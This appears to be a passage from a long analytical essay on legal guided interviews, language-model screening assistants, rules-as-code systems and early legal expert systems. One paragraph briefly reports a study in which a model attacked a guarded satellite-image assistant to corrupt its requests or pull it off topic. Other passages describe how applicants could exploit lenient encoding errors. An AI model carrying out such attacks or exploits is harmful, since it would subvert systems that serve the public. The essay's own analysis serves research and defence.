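An assistant for tenants in Missouri gives the model both of those powers. Steenhuis and Westermann built it with docassemble and piloted it with four legal-aid organisations (*Getting in the Door*, 2024). Ordinary code checks where the tenant lives and some statutory requirements. The tenant then describes the problem in their own words, and GPT-4-turbo reads the description and the organisation's rules for accepting housing cases. The model then either says whether the tenant qualifies or asks a follow-up question, up to ten times.

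To test the model's first reply, the researchers prepared 16 tenants' stories and worked out the right response to each under the rules of three organisations, which made 48 cases. They ran eight models on every case. GPT-4-turbo did best, giving the expected response in 39 cases, and two of its nine misses were mistakes in the answer key. Across all 384 results, the models wrongly turned a tenant away 3 times and wrongly accepted one 49 times. The expected response was a refusal or a further question in 240 of those results, so the models wrongly accepted about a fifth of these, even though nobody was trying to fool them.

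Steenhuis and Westermann wanted the assistant to err toward accepting tenants, because a tenant it wrongly accepts still goes on to a full interview with staff, while one it wrongly rejects may never get help. If a court let the same model grant fee waivers, its lenient decisions would be final, and applicants who exaggerated would benefit most.

A legal-aid attorney also reviewed 11 longer conversations, in which the researchers played tenants who gave out information a little at a time. The attorney judged the overall result correct in 8 of them and found that the model had missed a useful follow-up question in 7. Some of those questions may have gone beyond what a first screening needs. But unlike a model, a program that uses backward chaining cannot skip a fact that the rule requires.

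Models also ask for too much information. Lauritsen and Westermann gave GPT-4o 15 flawed drafts of letters and contracts, with requirements for each, and told it to ask only for the required information, but it sometimes asked for more. One employment contract template had a slot for whether the employee was entitled to seminar days, and the model asked how many. It then used such answers to change wording that the template was supposed to lock, and only one of the five finished employment contracts complied with its instructions. Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but a program that stores the template and fills in the slots does not depend on a model following them.

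*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an NVIDIA toolkit that combines set flows with free conversation. Developers write the flows in a language called Colang. When a message arrives, a model gives it a short label for its meaning, using similar labelled messages as examples. If the label matches one of the developer's flows, that flow fixes the next step. Otherwise, the model generates the next step.

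Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant with a flow for booking bus tickets, which should improvise a similar flow when a customer wants to book a flight. This is useful for a travel company, but it gives the model the most freedom with messages nobody planned for. In the court's flow, by contrast, the assistant repeats its question when a reply doesn't fit any expected answer. Matching can also go wrong, and *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the toolkit's effectiveness as closely tied to how it finds similar examples. Rebedea and colleagues tested the flows on 231 banking messages covering 77 purposes, none written as attacks. They advise developers not to rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

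In *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026) tested a guard built with this toolkit by placing it in front of an assistant that finds satellite images. A language model attacked the assistant over several turns, trying to corrupt its requests to the image catalogue, pull it off topic or make it behave inappropriately. Another model scored each attack from 0 to 1, and every attack scored 0 when the guard was in place. With safety instructions in the system prompt instead, average scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.22 depending on the attack's aim, but some attempts to corrupt requests or change the subject scored 1.

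A guard that blocked every message would also score 0. Gao and colleagues found conversations with the guard "overly rigid" and switched it off for the rest of their experiments. They did not report its benign success rate, the share of legitimate tasks that users could still complete. The guard also filtered a free conversation rather than replacing it with set questions, so its perfect score is weak evidence about the court's design. Nobody appears to have published an attack on a guided legal interview that uses a model.

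### What fixed questions cost the people who answer them

People get stuck even in simple flows. *Improvements to smart answers* (2014), a post on a GOV.UK blog, describes user research in which people were confused because each new page began with the questions they had already answered. The layout was at fault, and the designers could test a different one.

Questions that mistranslate the law are harder to spot. docassemble's manual includes a Pennsylvania statute that lets some grandparents seek custody if, among other conditions, their relationship with the child "began" with a parent's consent or under a court order. The sample interview asks whether a parent agreed "at some point" to let the grandparent care for the child. If a grandmother's relationship with the child began without consent but a parent agreed a year later, she would truthfully answer yes, and the program would record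 a false fact. She might have mentioned the order of events in free conversation, but she can't do so with a yes-or-no button.

A flow also fails people whose circumstances its designers did not foresee. If Mara did seasonal work, no single monthly figure would describe her income properly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out the same weakness in a customer-service assistant that accepts only requests similar to those on a prepared list, because it will block legitimate requests that nobody thought of. Designers can add questions, but they will have to keep updating them. According to Steenhuis and Westermann, the kinds of case that a legal-aid organisation accepts can change from week to week, which is one reason they gave the rules to a model as plain text.

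Some questions need a long answer. LawHelp Interactive, a free American service, has used guided interviews to deliver more than a million packages of legal documents a year for the last several years. Its interview for people in Washington State who want a court order against domestic violence asks detailed questions, then gives them an empty box for a long account of what happened. Lauritsen and Westermann say that users are largely on their own at that point. The count of more than a million covers only delivered packages, so it leaves out anyone who gave up at the box.

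Supporters of a conversational front end reply that it can reduce these losses without affecting the decision. Lauritsen and Westermann propose a help button beside the box that would open a chat, in speech or writing, in the user's own language. The chat would draw on the user's earlier answers, ask about what is missing and draft an account for the user to approve. There is some support for this, since GPT-4o asked about every missing item in 14 of the 15 drafts in their experiment, and the attorney in Missouri gave that assistant full marks for being easy to understand. But the researchers supplied the drafts and the answers themselves, and neither study measured whether more members of the public finished.

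A model that drafts an applicant's statement, rather than only explaining terms, may also add details the applicant never gave. When a tenant said that a leak had ruined his computer, GPT-4o wrote that the computer was essential to his personal and professional life and that he had suffered financial loss. Lauritsen and Westermann did not count this as a made-up fact because they wanted to allow for argument, but they recognised that it could be an embellishment. In a hardship claim, such details can decide the case. If one model turned Mara's nursing bills into a statement that she could no longer afford food, and another model read that statement to decide *H*, she could win on facts she never gave, without trying to manipulate anything. The court could let the model ask questions and explain terms but leave the writing to Mara, though applicants who find writing hard would then get less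 help.

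## Law written as executable rules, and where governments use it

Set questions can give the court's program answers of the right type, but Mara gets the right outcome only if the program also applies the right rule to them. Somebody has to write that rule in a form a computer can run. Governments use the term "rules as code" for publishing or implementing legislation and policy in this form.

### How a provision becomes code

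*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language designed with lawyers for translating statutes into code. Its main example is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home from tax. The first paragraph requires sellers to have owned the home, and used it as their main home, for at least two of the last five years. A later paragraph caps the tax-free profit at $250,000, and the next one raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. A programmer who stopped after the first paragraph would leave out the cap.

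The programmer first lists the facts that the provision needs, such as the dates when each spouse owned the home and when each lived there, and then defines the terms. Catala has no built-in year, so the programmer has to say what a year means. For section 121, a regulation fixes a year at 365 days, so two years means 730 days. Someone who bought a home on 1 March 2023 would reach 730 days on 28 February 2025, a day before the second anniversary, because 2024 was a leap year. The programmer must also decide whether the two years of ownership and the two years of living there can be different years. They can, although the statute does not say so explicitly.

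Conditions become comparisons joined by "and" and "or", as in the fee-waiver formula. Exceptions are harder, because statutes usually state a general rule first and change it afterwards. Catala keeps that order, so each paragraph of the law can sit directly above its code. Suppose the court adds a sentence to its fee rule that raises the savings limit to 10,000 for applicants aged 66 or over. In Catala's style, the two limits would look like this:

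```
definition savings_limit equals 3,000

exception definition savings_limit
  under condition age >= 66
  consequence equals 10,000
```

If Mara is 45, the exception does not apply and her limit stays at 3,000. For a 70-year-old, the limit is 10,000. Catala handles this with default logic, a formal logic for rules that hold unless an exception applies. It turns each definition into a term

$$\langle e_1, \ldots, e_n \mid c :- v \rangle$$

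where the *e*s are the exceptions, *c* is the condition of the general rule and *v* is its value. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the result is that exception's value. If none applies and *c* is true, the result is *v*. If two or more apply, the program stops with an error.

Suppose another amendment gives full-time carers a savings limit of 6,000. A carer aged 70 now fits both exceptions, and the rule does not determine which one applies. The Catala program stops at such a case until somebody ranks the exceptions. This is useful because an ordinary chain of if-statements would return whichever limit the programmer put first, and people might not notice that the order was a legal choice. But the Catala program stops only when it is run on such a case, so a tester still has to think of trying a carer aged 70.

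OpenFisca, an open-source project that began in France, takes the more conventional approach of writing rules in Python. This general-purpose language has no special notation for a legal rule and its exceptions, so programmers have to specify in their code which takes priority. The OpenFisca file for French family benefits had 365 lines in 2021. The Catala version had about 1,500, including the text of the law.

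Dates are hard to handle in any language. If the court raised the savings limit to 3,500 on 1 January and Mara had applied in December, her savings of 3,200 would be within the new limit but over the old one. A transitional provision might determine which limit applies to her, and it might be at the end of the amending document, far from the rule itself. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied such a provision in South Korea. In 2015, the country changed its test for which companies count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and financing benefits. A provision attached to the amending decree let companies that already had the status keep it until 31 March 2018. Bae encoded the law with and without this provision and compared the results with what listed companies had disclosed about their own status. For 2015 to 2017, including the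 provision raised agreement from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent.

### Where governments use encoded law

Programs have applied tax and benefit law to real cases for decades, mostly out of public view. Publishing the rules as code is newer, and most of the published code is used only to advise people.

France's tax authority processed the whole country's income tax returns with a system designed in 1990, according to Merigoux and colleagues. The system had 80,000 lines in an in-house language and 6,000 in C, and only a handful of experts could audit it. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko reverse-engineered it and built Mlang, an open-source replacement for its core. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021) reported that the authority was officially moving to Mlang in production, but it is unclear whether that move is now complete. Bae notes that Mlang passed the authority's own tests,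 which lawyers had written, including all 476 usable cases for 2018.

The French state also has an online benefits simulator whose source code belongs to OpenFisca. People use it to find out which benefits they may be entitled to, but it does not award them. Merigoux and colleagues built a second simulator, for family benefits, to demonstrate Catala.

Australia has the most recent government programme, run by GovCMS, which provides the platform for many Australian government websites. Its *Introducing Rules as Code* reported in June 2025 that a 12-month pilot had produced 14 experimental projects with 12 agencies. *Rules as Code (RaC)*, also from GovCMS, gives a later count of 16 prototypes with 13 agencies over 18 months. The teams wrote each rule in plain English, turned it into structured questions, coded it in OpenFisca and built a web form for it. This phase ended in late 2025, according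 to GovCMS's *Turning policy in to logic*.

GovCMS now offers the technology to agencies for production use. It lists chatbots among the channels that could draw on the same encoded rules, and a chatbot that did so would come close to the court's design. The announcement does not name any agency with a live service that uses the technology.

GovCMS names one service already in use elsewhere, the New South Wales government's community gaming check. A web form asks the organiser of a gaming activity or trade promotion questions, then tells them whether they need permission under the state's 2018 Act and 2020 regulation. A wrong answer could lead someone to break the law, but the form does not issue permission.

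New Zealand's work is better known from analysis than from a live service. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) refers readers to *Legislation as Code*, a 2021 in-depth study of that work by Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes. Digital Government Hub also notes that, as of March 2025, no US government agency had open-sourced its code for deciding benefit eligibility.

| System | What it does | Decides real cases? | Latest known status |
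|---|---|---|---|
| French income tax program | Calculates tax | Yes | Tax authority moving to Mlang in 2021 |
| French benefits simulator (OpenFisca) | Estimates entitlements | No | Online in 2021 |
| Family benefits simulator (Catala) | Demonstrates the language | No | Research project in 2021 |
| New South Wales community gaming check | Tells organisers whether they need permission | No | In use in June 2025 |
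| GovCMS programme | Builds eligibility checkers, calculators and similar tools | No, these were prototypes | Available to agencies for production use |

These projects show that governments can run encoded law at the scale of a national tax system, but none appears to have published a test of whether people can manipulate it into giving a wrong result. Merigoux and colleagues compared their program's results with the official simulator's, and GovCMS reports the number of prototypes and lessons from building them. Even for a plain web form, testers could have measured how often a false answer or a gap in the rules produces a result that the law forbids.

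### How far people agree when they encode the same law

Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a central step in Catala's compiler preserves a program's meaning. The proof guards against errors in turning Catala code into running software, but translating the statute into Catala still depends on people reading the law correctly.

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested how much such readings vary. They asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act independently, in two rounds of up to seven and a half hours each. The first round covered exceptions to copyright, such as those for research, parody and news reporting. Before the second round, which covered different sections, the three spent two hours agreeing on a list of basic terms. Each term was a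 true-or-false statement, for example that a work is a computer program.

The researchers measured the similarity of each pair of encodings as

$$\frac{\text{number of items the two encodings share}}{\text{average number of items in the two encodings}}$$

They calculated this separately for terms and for whole rules, then again after tidying the code, for example by making tenses and naming styles consistent.

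| Average similarity | First round (%) | After agreeing on terms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27 | 57.64 |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62 | 84.86 |
| Whole rules, as written | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Whole rules, after tidying | 16.85 | 38.72 |

Even after the meeting and the tidying, well over half of the rules did not match. But these figures measure differences in the code's text, not in its results. One coder can write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, and both versions will decide every case the same way. For the research exception, one participant used a single term for "research or study" where another used eight. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because there were only three coders and each round used different sections.

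Witt and colleagues found some disagreements that tidying could not remove, because the Act's words were vague or its grammar allowed two readings. Such differences can change outcomes. Bae cites an analysis by Coppola (2026) of Italy's electoral law, in which different deputies won seats under competing readings of the law, even with the same 2022 votes. So to check whether two encodings of its fee rule agree, a court should run both on the same cases instead of comparing their text.

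Legal review can miss serious errors in the code. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law graduate students Catala code for the start of section 121, with a planted error that reversed a comparison. Seven students were willing to certify that the code matched the law, but five of them had not noticed that it did the opposite of what the statute required. The researchers found the result encouraging because the students had never programmed and had only a two-hour introduction. The students were also French and reading American tax law. Still, running a single well-chosen example would have exposed the error.

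### What happens when models write the rules

Encoding law by hand is slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to encode about 15 per cent of section 121. Language models could do much of this work, and their results have improved quickly.

In 2024, two groups at Georgetown University ran the Policy2Code challenge, in which teams used language models to turn benefits policy into plain-language logic and code. Twelve teams presented their work that September. According to the Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network Showcases Twelve Generative AI Experiments for Benefits Policy*, one lesson was that methods with human checking would do better in the near term.

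The organisers also ran four experiments of their own, which Digital Government Hub published in March 2025. The experiments used the rules for SNAP, which helps Americans buy food, and Medicaid, which provides health cover for people on low incomes. The models are now old, but the kinds of mistake they made are still worth knowing.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o eligibility questions. Answers about who qualifies for a programme averaged only 2 out of 5 for completeness. In the second, they gave GPT-4o the official policy manuals, and its answers averaged above 4 out of 5 for accuracy in every state but never above 3.2 for completeness. When asked who is eligible for SNAP in Georgia, the model once gave an age range of 53 to 59, which came from a rule about a work programme. If a summary omits conditions, a rule based on it can be dangerously lenient,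 even if each sentence of the summary looks accurate.

In the third experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o a template with blanks for values such as income limits. Without the manuals, the model got every income and asset limit wrong for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. With passages retrieved from the manuals, it filled in everything correctly except a few items, such as Georgia's certification period, where the researchers had not included the relevant document. The result suggests that it makes sense for people to design the structure of the rule and for a model to look up the numbers.

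In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a program that decides whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. A short prompt produced a program that ran but gave incorrect results, and detailed instructions produced one that was partly correct. Breaking the job into a summary, an outline and then code worked badly because each step lost details from the one before. The outline exempted every caretaker, although the policy exempted only caretakers of a young child or an incapacitated person. The final program did not run, but if it had, someone could have avoided registering by truthfully saying that they looked after a healthy teenager.

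*Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) reports a later benchmark in which models had to translate French tax law into Catala. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid code 88.8 per cent of the time, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026). But syntactically valid code can still misstate the law. The fee-waiver formula with a misplaced pair of brackets is valid, for example, but grants waivers to non-residents.

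*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code written by models computed the right tax. The models turned 26 US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code, with a separate function for each box on a form. The researchers ran the code on worked tax returns, and the model rewrote the function for any box that had the wrong value. They then tested the program on accountant-written returns that the system had never seen. The table compares this method with translating the forms in one pass and with ordinary self-debugging, in which the model revises its code after seeing the results.

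| Model | One-pass translation (% of returns correct) | Self-debugging (%) | Box-by-box repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.0 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When GPT-6 calculated each return directly, without writing a program, it got 38 per cent right, or 66 per cent with web search. That supports the court's plan to let code decide instead of a model. The comparison may not be exact, because Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51 returns, but the percentages are consistent with 50 returns for direct calculation and 40 for the programs. The box-by-box method also did worse than ordinary self-debugging for three of the seven models, so GPT-6 contributed more to the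 perfect score than the method did.

Tax forms are also a favourable case, because the tax authority has done most of the legal interpretation before the model starts, by turning the statute into numbered boxes with instructions for ordinary people. The court's fee rule, with its income and savings limits, is closer to a tax form than to the Copyright Act, except for the hardship clause.

Bae's Korean study is the best check on scores like these, because it compared the same programs with both Bae's own encoding of the law and 10,901 disclosures, each giving one company's status in one year. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the provisions it needed, its programs agreed with Bae's encoding in 98.9 per cent of cases but with the disclosures in 89.0 per cent. Bae's encoding itself matched 89.1 per cent of the disclosures, so the model had reproduced one person's reading of the law almost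 perfectly, including its gaps.

Not all of the remaining 11 per cent comes from bad encoding. The disclosures are the companies' own judgements, and some may be wrong. In a sample of 60 disagreements, about 27 per cent seemed to involve companies that had used up a grace period before the data began, and about 32 per cent seemed to involve tests of a company's independence, which Bae had left out for lack of ownership data. Even so, an organisation that tested its program only against the programmer's own reading of the rules would have found 98.9 per cent agreement and thought the program was nearly finished.

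### Why an encoding error is a security problem

If a rules engine contains an error in the applicant's favour, the error works every time for anyone whose facts fit it. Applicants don't need to rephrase anything or try again, as they might with a language model that breaks a rule only sometimes, and they can tell other people exactly which answers to give.

The missing independence tests in Bae's encoding show how large such a gap can be. In 333 of the disclosures, the company belonged to a large business group. The company claimed small or medium-sized status in only 12 of these, but the encoded rule granted it in 136. If an agency used that code to hand out benefits, companies in those groups could collect them by answering truthfully. Checking for suspicious input would not catch this, because the fault is in the rule.

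An attacker can also look for gaps systematically. Bae describes how Vernie and Grabmair (2026) used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to find cases where models' encodings of the same European Union provision disagree. Their aim was to find errors for experts to review. Someone with an agency's code and a more careful encoding of their own could use the same technique to find cases that the agency decides too generously.

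Other errors deny people what the law entitles them to. Nobody exploits these errors, but they recur just as reliably. Merigoux and colleagues cite a US government finding that nearly a million Americans received the wrong pandemic relief payment, or none, because the tax agency had implemented the rules incorrectly.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example of an unlawful rule applied at scale. Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, used an automated system to compare its records with tax data and demand money from people who appeared to have been overpaid. The system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights, although benefits depended on actual earnings in each fortnight. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, and properly claimed benefits while out of work in the second, would appear to have earned 1,000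 dollars every fortnight and to owe money.

Witt and colleagues attribute the false debts to legal errors encoded in the system. The government raised hundreds of thousands of these debts. In the resulting class action, the judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme "a shameful chapter", and the case ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

Robodebt is relevant because even a correct argument could do little to change its calculation, although it was not a rules-as-code project with published rules and nobody had manipulated it. Similarly, if the court's encoded rule is wrong, even a correct argument from Mara won't change the engine's output. The court would therefore need a person who can hear an appeal and overrule the engine, and a dishonest applicant could try to persuade that person too.

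### What publishing the code can fix

Supporters of rules as code reply that errors like these are a reason to publish law as code. People also misread statutes, they argue, and a mistake in published code is easier to find than one in a clerk's habits or a private system. Once someone corrects the code, the corrected rule applies to every later case. Rewriting a model's prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will apply the correction every time.

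Merigoux and colleagues compared the results of their program for French family benefits with those of the official simulator and found no differences. They then read the simulator's public source code and noticed that it left out an exception for families with one child in France's overseas territories. The developers fixed the error after the researchers reported it. Testing had not revealed the error, and the researchers would probably have missed it without access to the code.

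GovCMS found that turning policy into code often revealed ambiguities and gaps in the policy itself. If an agency discovers before launch that a 70-year-old carer fits two exceptions, for example, it can decide openly how the rules should treat that case before any applicant has a reason to push for one answer.

Some errors can be found automatically even when nobody has worked out the right answers. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* describes agents that test tax software by comparing the results for similar taxpayers. For the fee waiver, a tester could check that an applicant never gains a waiver by having more savings. This would catch a reversed comparison like the one that five law students approved, but not the misplaced brackets, because the formula with that error still responds in the right direction to every change in income, savings, residence or hardship. To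 find the bracket error, someone has to test the case of a non-resident in hardship and know that the applicant should be refused.

Publishing a rule's code helps attackers as well as reviewers. People wrongly rejected by a rule have reason to complain, but anyone who benefits from a lenient error has reason to keep quiet about it. The court risks little by publishing its code, because the rule is short enough for a tester to check completely. A national benefits system is too large for that, so its operator has to rely on testing samples and on outsiders who choose to examine the code.

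Bae's results suggest drawing the samples from waiver applications that judges have already decided. Before launch, the court could run its code on the facts the judges accepted and have a lawyer examine every case in which the program's result differs from the judge's. Some of these differences will be due to judges' mistakes, and the rest to errors in the program that the court will have found before an applicant does.

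## Why legal expert systems failed on open-textured terms

Judges' past decisions can show whether the court's program handles income and savings correctly. They will help much less with "exceptional hardship", because judges may have decided those claims case by case, without following a rule that a programmer could encode. Researchers met this difficulty in the 1980s when they built legal expert systems, which were programs meant to give legal advice.

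### What open texture is

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in his 1945 essay "Verifiability". He argued that no definition of an everyday word covers every situation that could arise. People use the word "cat" without trouble, but they would not know whether to still call an animal a cat if it looked like one and then grew to a gigantic size.

H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the people who made the rule may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. Somebody has to decide whether a quiet park matters more than the child's fun, because the meaning of "vehicle" does not settle whether the rule covers the toy.

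According to Bench-Capon and Visser's *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, Hart thought that every legal rule has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of uncertainty", and concluded that nobody can apply a rule in the penumbra by deduction. This is a serious problem for a rules engine, which can only deduce.

Other kinds of uncertainty, such as vagueness, look like open texture but need different remedies. The British Nationality Act 1981, for example, gives citizenship to some newborn infants found abandoned in the United Kingdom. "Newborn" is vague, and a baby found at five weeks is a borderline case. Parliament could remove most of the doubt by setting a maximum age in days. Waismann thought more exact rules could cure vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can foresee every case.

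An ambiguous term has two or more distinct meanings. Suppose an applicant for a fee waiver earns 1,600 a month before tax and 1,400 after it, and the income limit falls between those figures. She is under the limit only if "income" means income after tax. Once the court chooses a meaning, her case is easy to decide.

Discretion is different again, because the law gives somebody the power to choose. Under the 1981 Act, parents of some children born abroad have twelve months from the birth to apply for registration, but the Secretary of State may extend this to six years in special circumstances. If the parents apply when the child is three, a program has no right answer to find until the Secretary of State decides.

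"Exceptional hardship" has all of these features to some degree, except ambiguity. The amount of hardship required is vague, the kinds of hardship that count are open-ended, and whoever wrote the rule probably wanted to leave judges some choice. Bench-Capon and Prakken point out in *Introducing the Logic and Law Corner* that legislators often use abstract terms on purpose. A programmer who replaces such a term with a number may therefore be removing something the legislature included deliberately.

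### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known attempt to turn a statute into a program. The group, at Imperial College London, chose the 1981 Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and so new that courts had not yet interpreted it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The full translation had about 500 rules, and the group ran about 150 of them on a small computer.

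Section 1(1) gives citizenship to a person born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983 if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a British citizen or was settled in the country. In logical notation, a first version of the rule looks like this:

$$\text{Citizen}(x) \leftarrow \text{BornInUK}(x) \land \text{Born}(x, d) \land d \geq \text{1 Jan 1983} \land \text{ParentQualifies}(x, d)$$

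Here *x* is a person, *d* is a date and the arrow means "if". Two more rules set out when a parent qualifies, one for citizens and one for people settled in the country. The group wrote the rules in a form of Prolog, a logic-based programming language that uses backward chaining, as docassemble does.

In the sample session, the user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program asks when and where Peter was born, and the user answers that he was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983. When the program asks for his father's name, the user can type "why" to see the chain of rules that makes the father relevant. The father, William, was born in the United Kingdom in 1952. After several more questions about William, and two about whether Peter has ever lost his citizenship, the program confirms that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). The user can then type "how"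 to see the reasoning.

One of the questions about William is whether he had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. The answer is a legal conclusion that depends on another statute, but the program accepts the user's "yes" without checking it. Sergot and colleagues suggested that a human expert or an encoded version of the 1971 Act could supply the answer instead.

The 1981 Act also uses terms such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. Sergot and colleagues took what they called the simplest approach. They assumed that a vague term applies and attached it to the answer as a condition. The program would report that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, and someone else would have to find out whether he is. They considered adding rules of thumb drawn from past cases but decided against it.

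They treated the Secretary of State's discretion in much the same way. One rule covers applications made within twelve months, and a second covers later ones, adding the condition that the Secretary of State has decided to allow the application. This represents the law accurately, but only because the program leaves that decision to the Secretary of State.

### Leith's objection and the replies

Philip Leith started a doctorate on legal expert systems but came to think the whole approach was mistaken. In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), he argued that clear legal rules do not exist before somebody interprets them. Judges read a provision in light of the facts of the case and other sources, and they sometimes find exceptions that nobody had written down. On this view, a programmer who starts from the words of a statute has skipped most of the legal work.

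Leith's later evidence came from interviews that he and John Morison conducted with barristers about their work. One barrister told them that the success of almost every case depends on the judge. Another described disputes over alcohol licences, in which businesses pay to fight over every word of the statute. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010), Leith describes law as a contest and ridicules the idea of two opponents in court each waving a computer printout in their favour.

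However, barristers mostly see cases that people think are worth fighting over. If an applicant clearly lives in the country and has no savings and almost no income, nobody is likely to hire a barrister to dispute her fee waiver. Leith's interviews are good evidence that contested cases depend on interpretation, but they give little evidence of how many routine applications do.

The nationality program gives him some support. The Act treats an abandoned infant as if the conditions of section 1(1) held, which implies that the child is a citizen from birth. The date of birth may be unknown, so the programmers made citizenship begin on the date somebody found the child. Sergot and colleagues acknowledged that this was an approximation they could easily change, but a user who saw only the answer would not know that anyone had made a choice.

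The dispute reached the *Guardian*, where Robert Kowalski, one of the program's designers, replied in April 1987. In the group's 1986 paper, Sergot and colleagues had already written that they were trying only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning. But Leith was criticizing a view Kowalski had expressed, and he quotes a 1980 statement in which Kowalski called first-order predicate logic the only suitable language for representing information.

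Kowalski and Sergot gave a fuller answer in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990). They thought a simple system with one fixed interpretation of a text could help with the routine administration of complex law. A system that dealt with vagueness and ambiguity would need several interpretations, which might conflict, and they considered it more suitable for helping to advise citizens. Here they conceded a good deal to Leith. The court's assistant is supposed to do both jobs, since it tells applicants where they stand and also makes decisions.

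Richard Susskind, a lawyer who helped to build expert systems, defended them on other grounds. As Gordon (1990), in *An Abductive Theory of Legal Issues*, recounts, Susskind accused Leith of confusing clear rules with clear cases. The rule about vehicles in the park is unclear at its edges, but a lorry in the park is a clear case. Gordon expresses this idea of a clear case in logic. If *L* is the law, *F* the facts and *W* the outcome in question, a case is clear when

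$$L \cup F \models W \quad \text{or} \quad L \cup F \models \neg W$$

where ⊨ means that what follows it can be deduced from what comes before. If neither holds, someone has to use judgement.

Gordon agreed with Leith that this is too simple, because judges change existing rules as well as adding new ones. Gordon proposed calling a case clear if every known interpretation of the law gives the same result. Suppose some judges count a parent's nursing bills as hardship and others count only the applicant's own expenses. Then Mara's case is hard. Someone with the same income and savings of 2,900 gets the waiver on either view, so that person's case is clear. A new decision can turn a clear case into a hard one, so a program using this test needs an up-to-date list of interpretations.

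### Attempts to make programs handle open terms

In a 1987 book, Anne Gardner tried to have a program find the hard legal questions by itself. She used law school exam questions on offer and acceptance, the steps in making a contract. The program answered the easy questions by deduction and picked out the hard ones. According to Gordon, it treated a question as hard when the answer involved a term that competing rules defined differently. In a review of the book, Susskind quotes her aim of building a model that would make sense to both legal theorists and AI researchers.

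Gardner's program could identify a hard question but did not have to settle it. Bench-Capon and Visser find this kind of division unsatisfying, because easy and hard cases are difficult to separate and much of legal reasoning happens in the hard ones. But identifying the hard cases would be enough for a court that wants to know which applications need a judge. The greater difficulty is that examination questions come with reliable facts, whereas applicants may not give reliable facts because they have an interest in how the program sorts their cases.

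From 1985, Trevor Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot worked on representing open texture with rules that could support both sides of a question. Such a program can set out the arguments for and against calling something hardship, then leave the choice to a person. Later researchers tried to automate the choice as well. Some gave priority to the more specific rule, and Jaap Hage developed a logic in which one set of reasons can outweigh another. But somebody still has to decide which reasons outweigh which, and people may disagree about that in a new kind of case.

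Uri Schild's version is more modest and probably more useful to the court. It lists some conditions that are enough for a term to apply and others that are enough to rule it out, and leaves all other cases undecided. The court might decide that losing one's home in a fire always counts as exceptional hardship and that the cost of a holiday never does. Mara's nursing bills would be on neither list, so the program would report that it had no answer.

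Other researchers started from past cases instead of rules. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley described most fully in 1990, dealt with trade secrets. It compared cases along what he called dimensions, each of which favours one side more as it increases or decreases. One dimension was the number of outsiders who knew the secret. If a company won a past case after telling ten outsiders, a company that told five has at least as strong a claim on that point, and one that told fifty has a weaker claim.

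HYPO used these comparisons to order the past cases by how well they matched the new one, rather than adding them into a score. This gave each side precedents to argue from. For hardship, one dimension might be the share of income that goes on care. If Mara spends 700 of her 1,400 a month on the nursing home, she could cite a successful applicant who spent 40 per cent. The court might reply by citing a refused application in which the money had also gone to a relative.

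SHYSTER, which James Popple built at the Australian National University in 1993, went further and predicted an outcome. Popple had earlier published "Legal Expert Systems: The Inadequacy of a Rule-based Approach" (1990). SHYSTER described each case by a list of weighted attributes and calculated how far the new case was from each past one. It then generated an argument that the new case should have the same outcome as the nearest past case, listed the similarities and differences, and warned the user when its prediction was in doubt.

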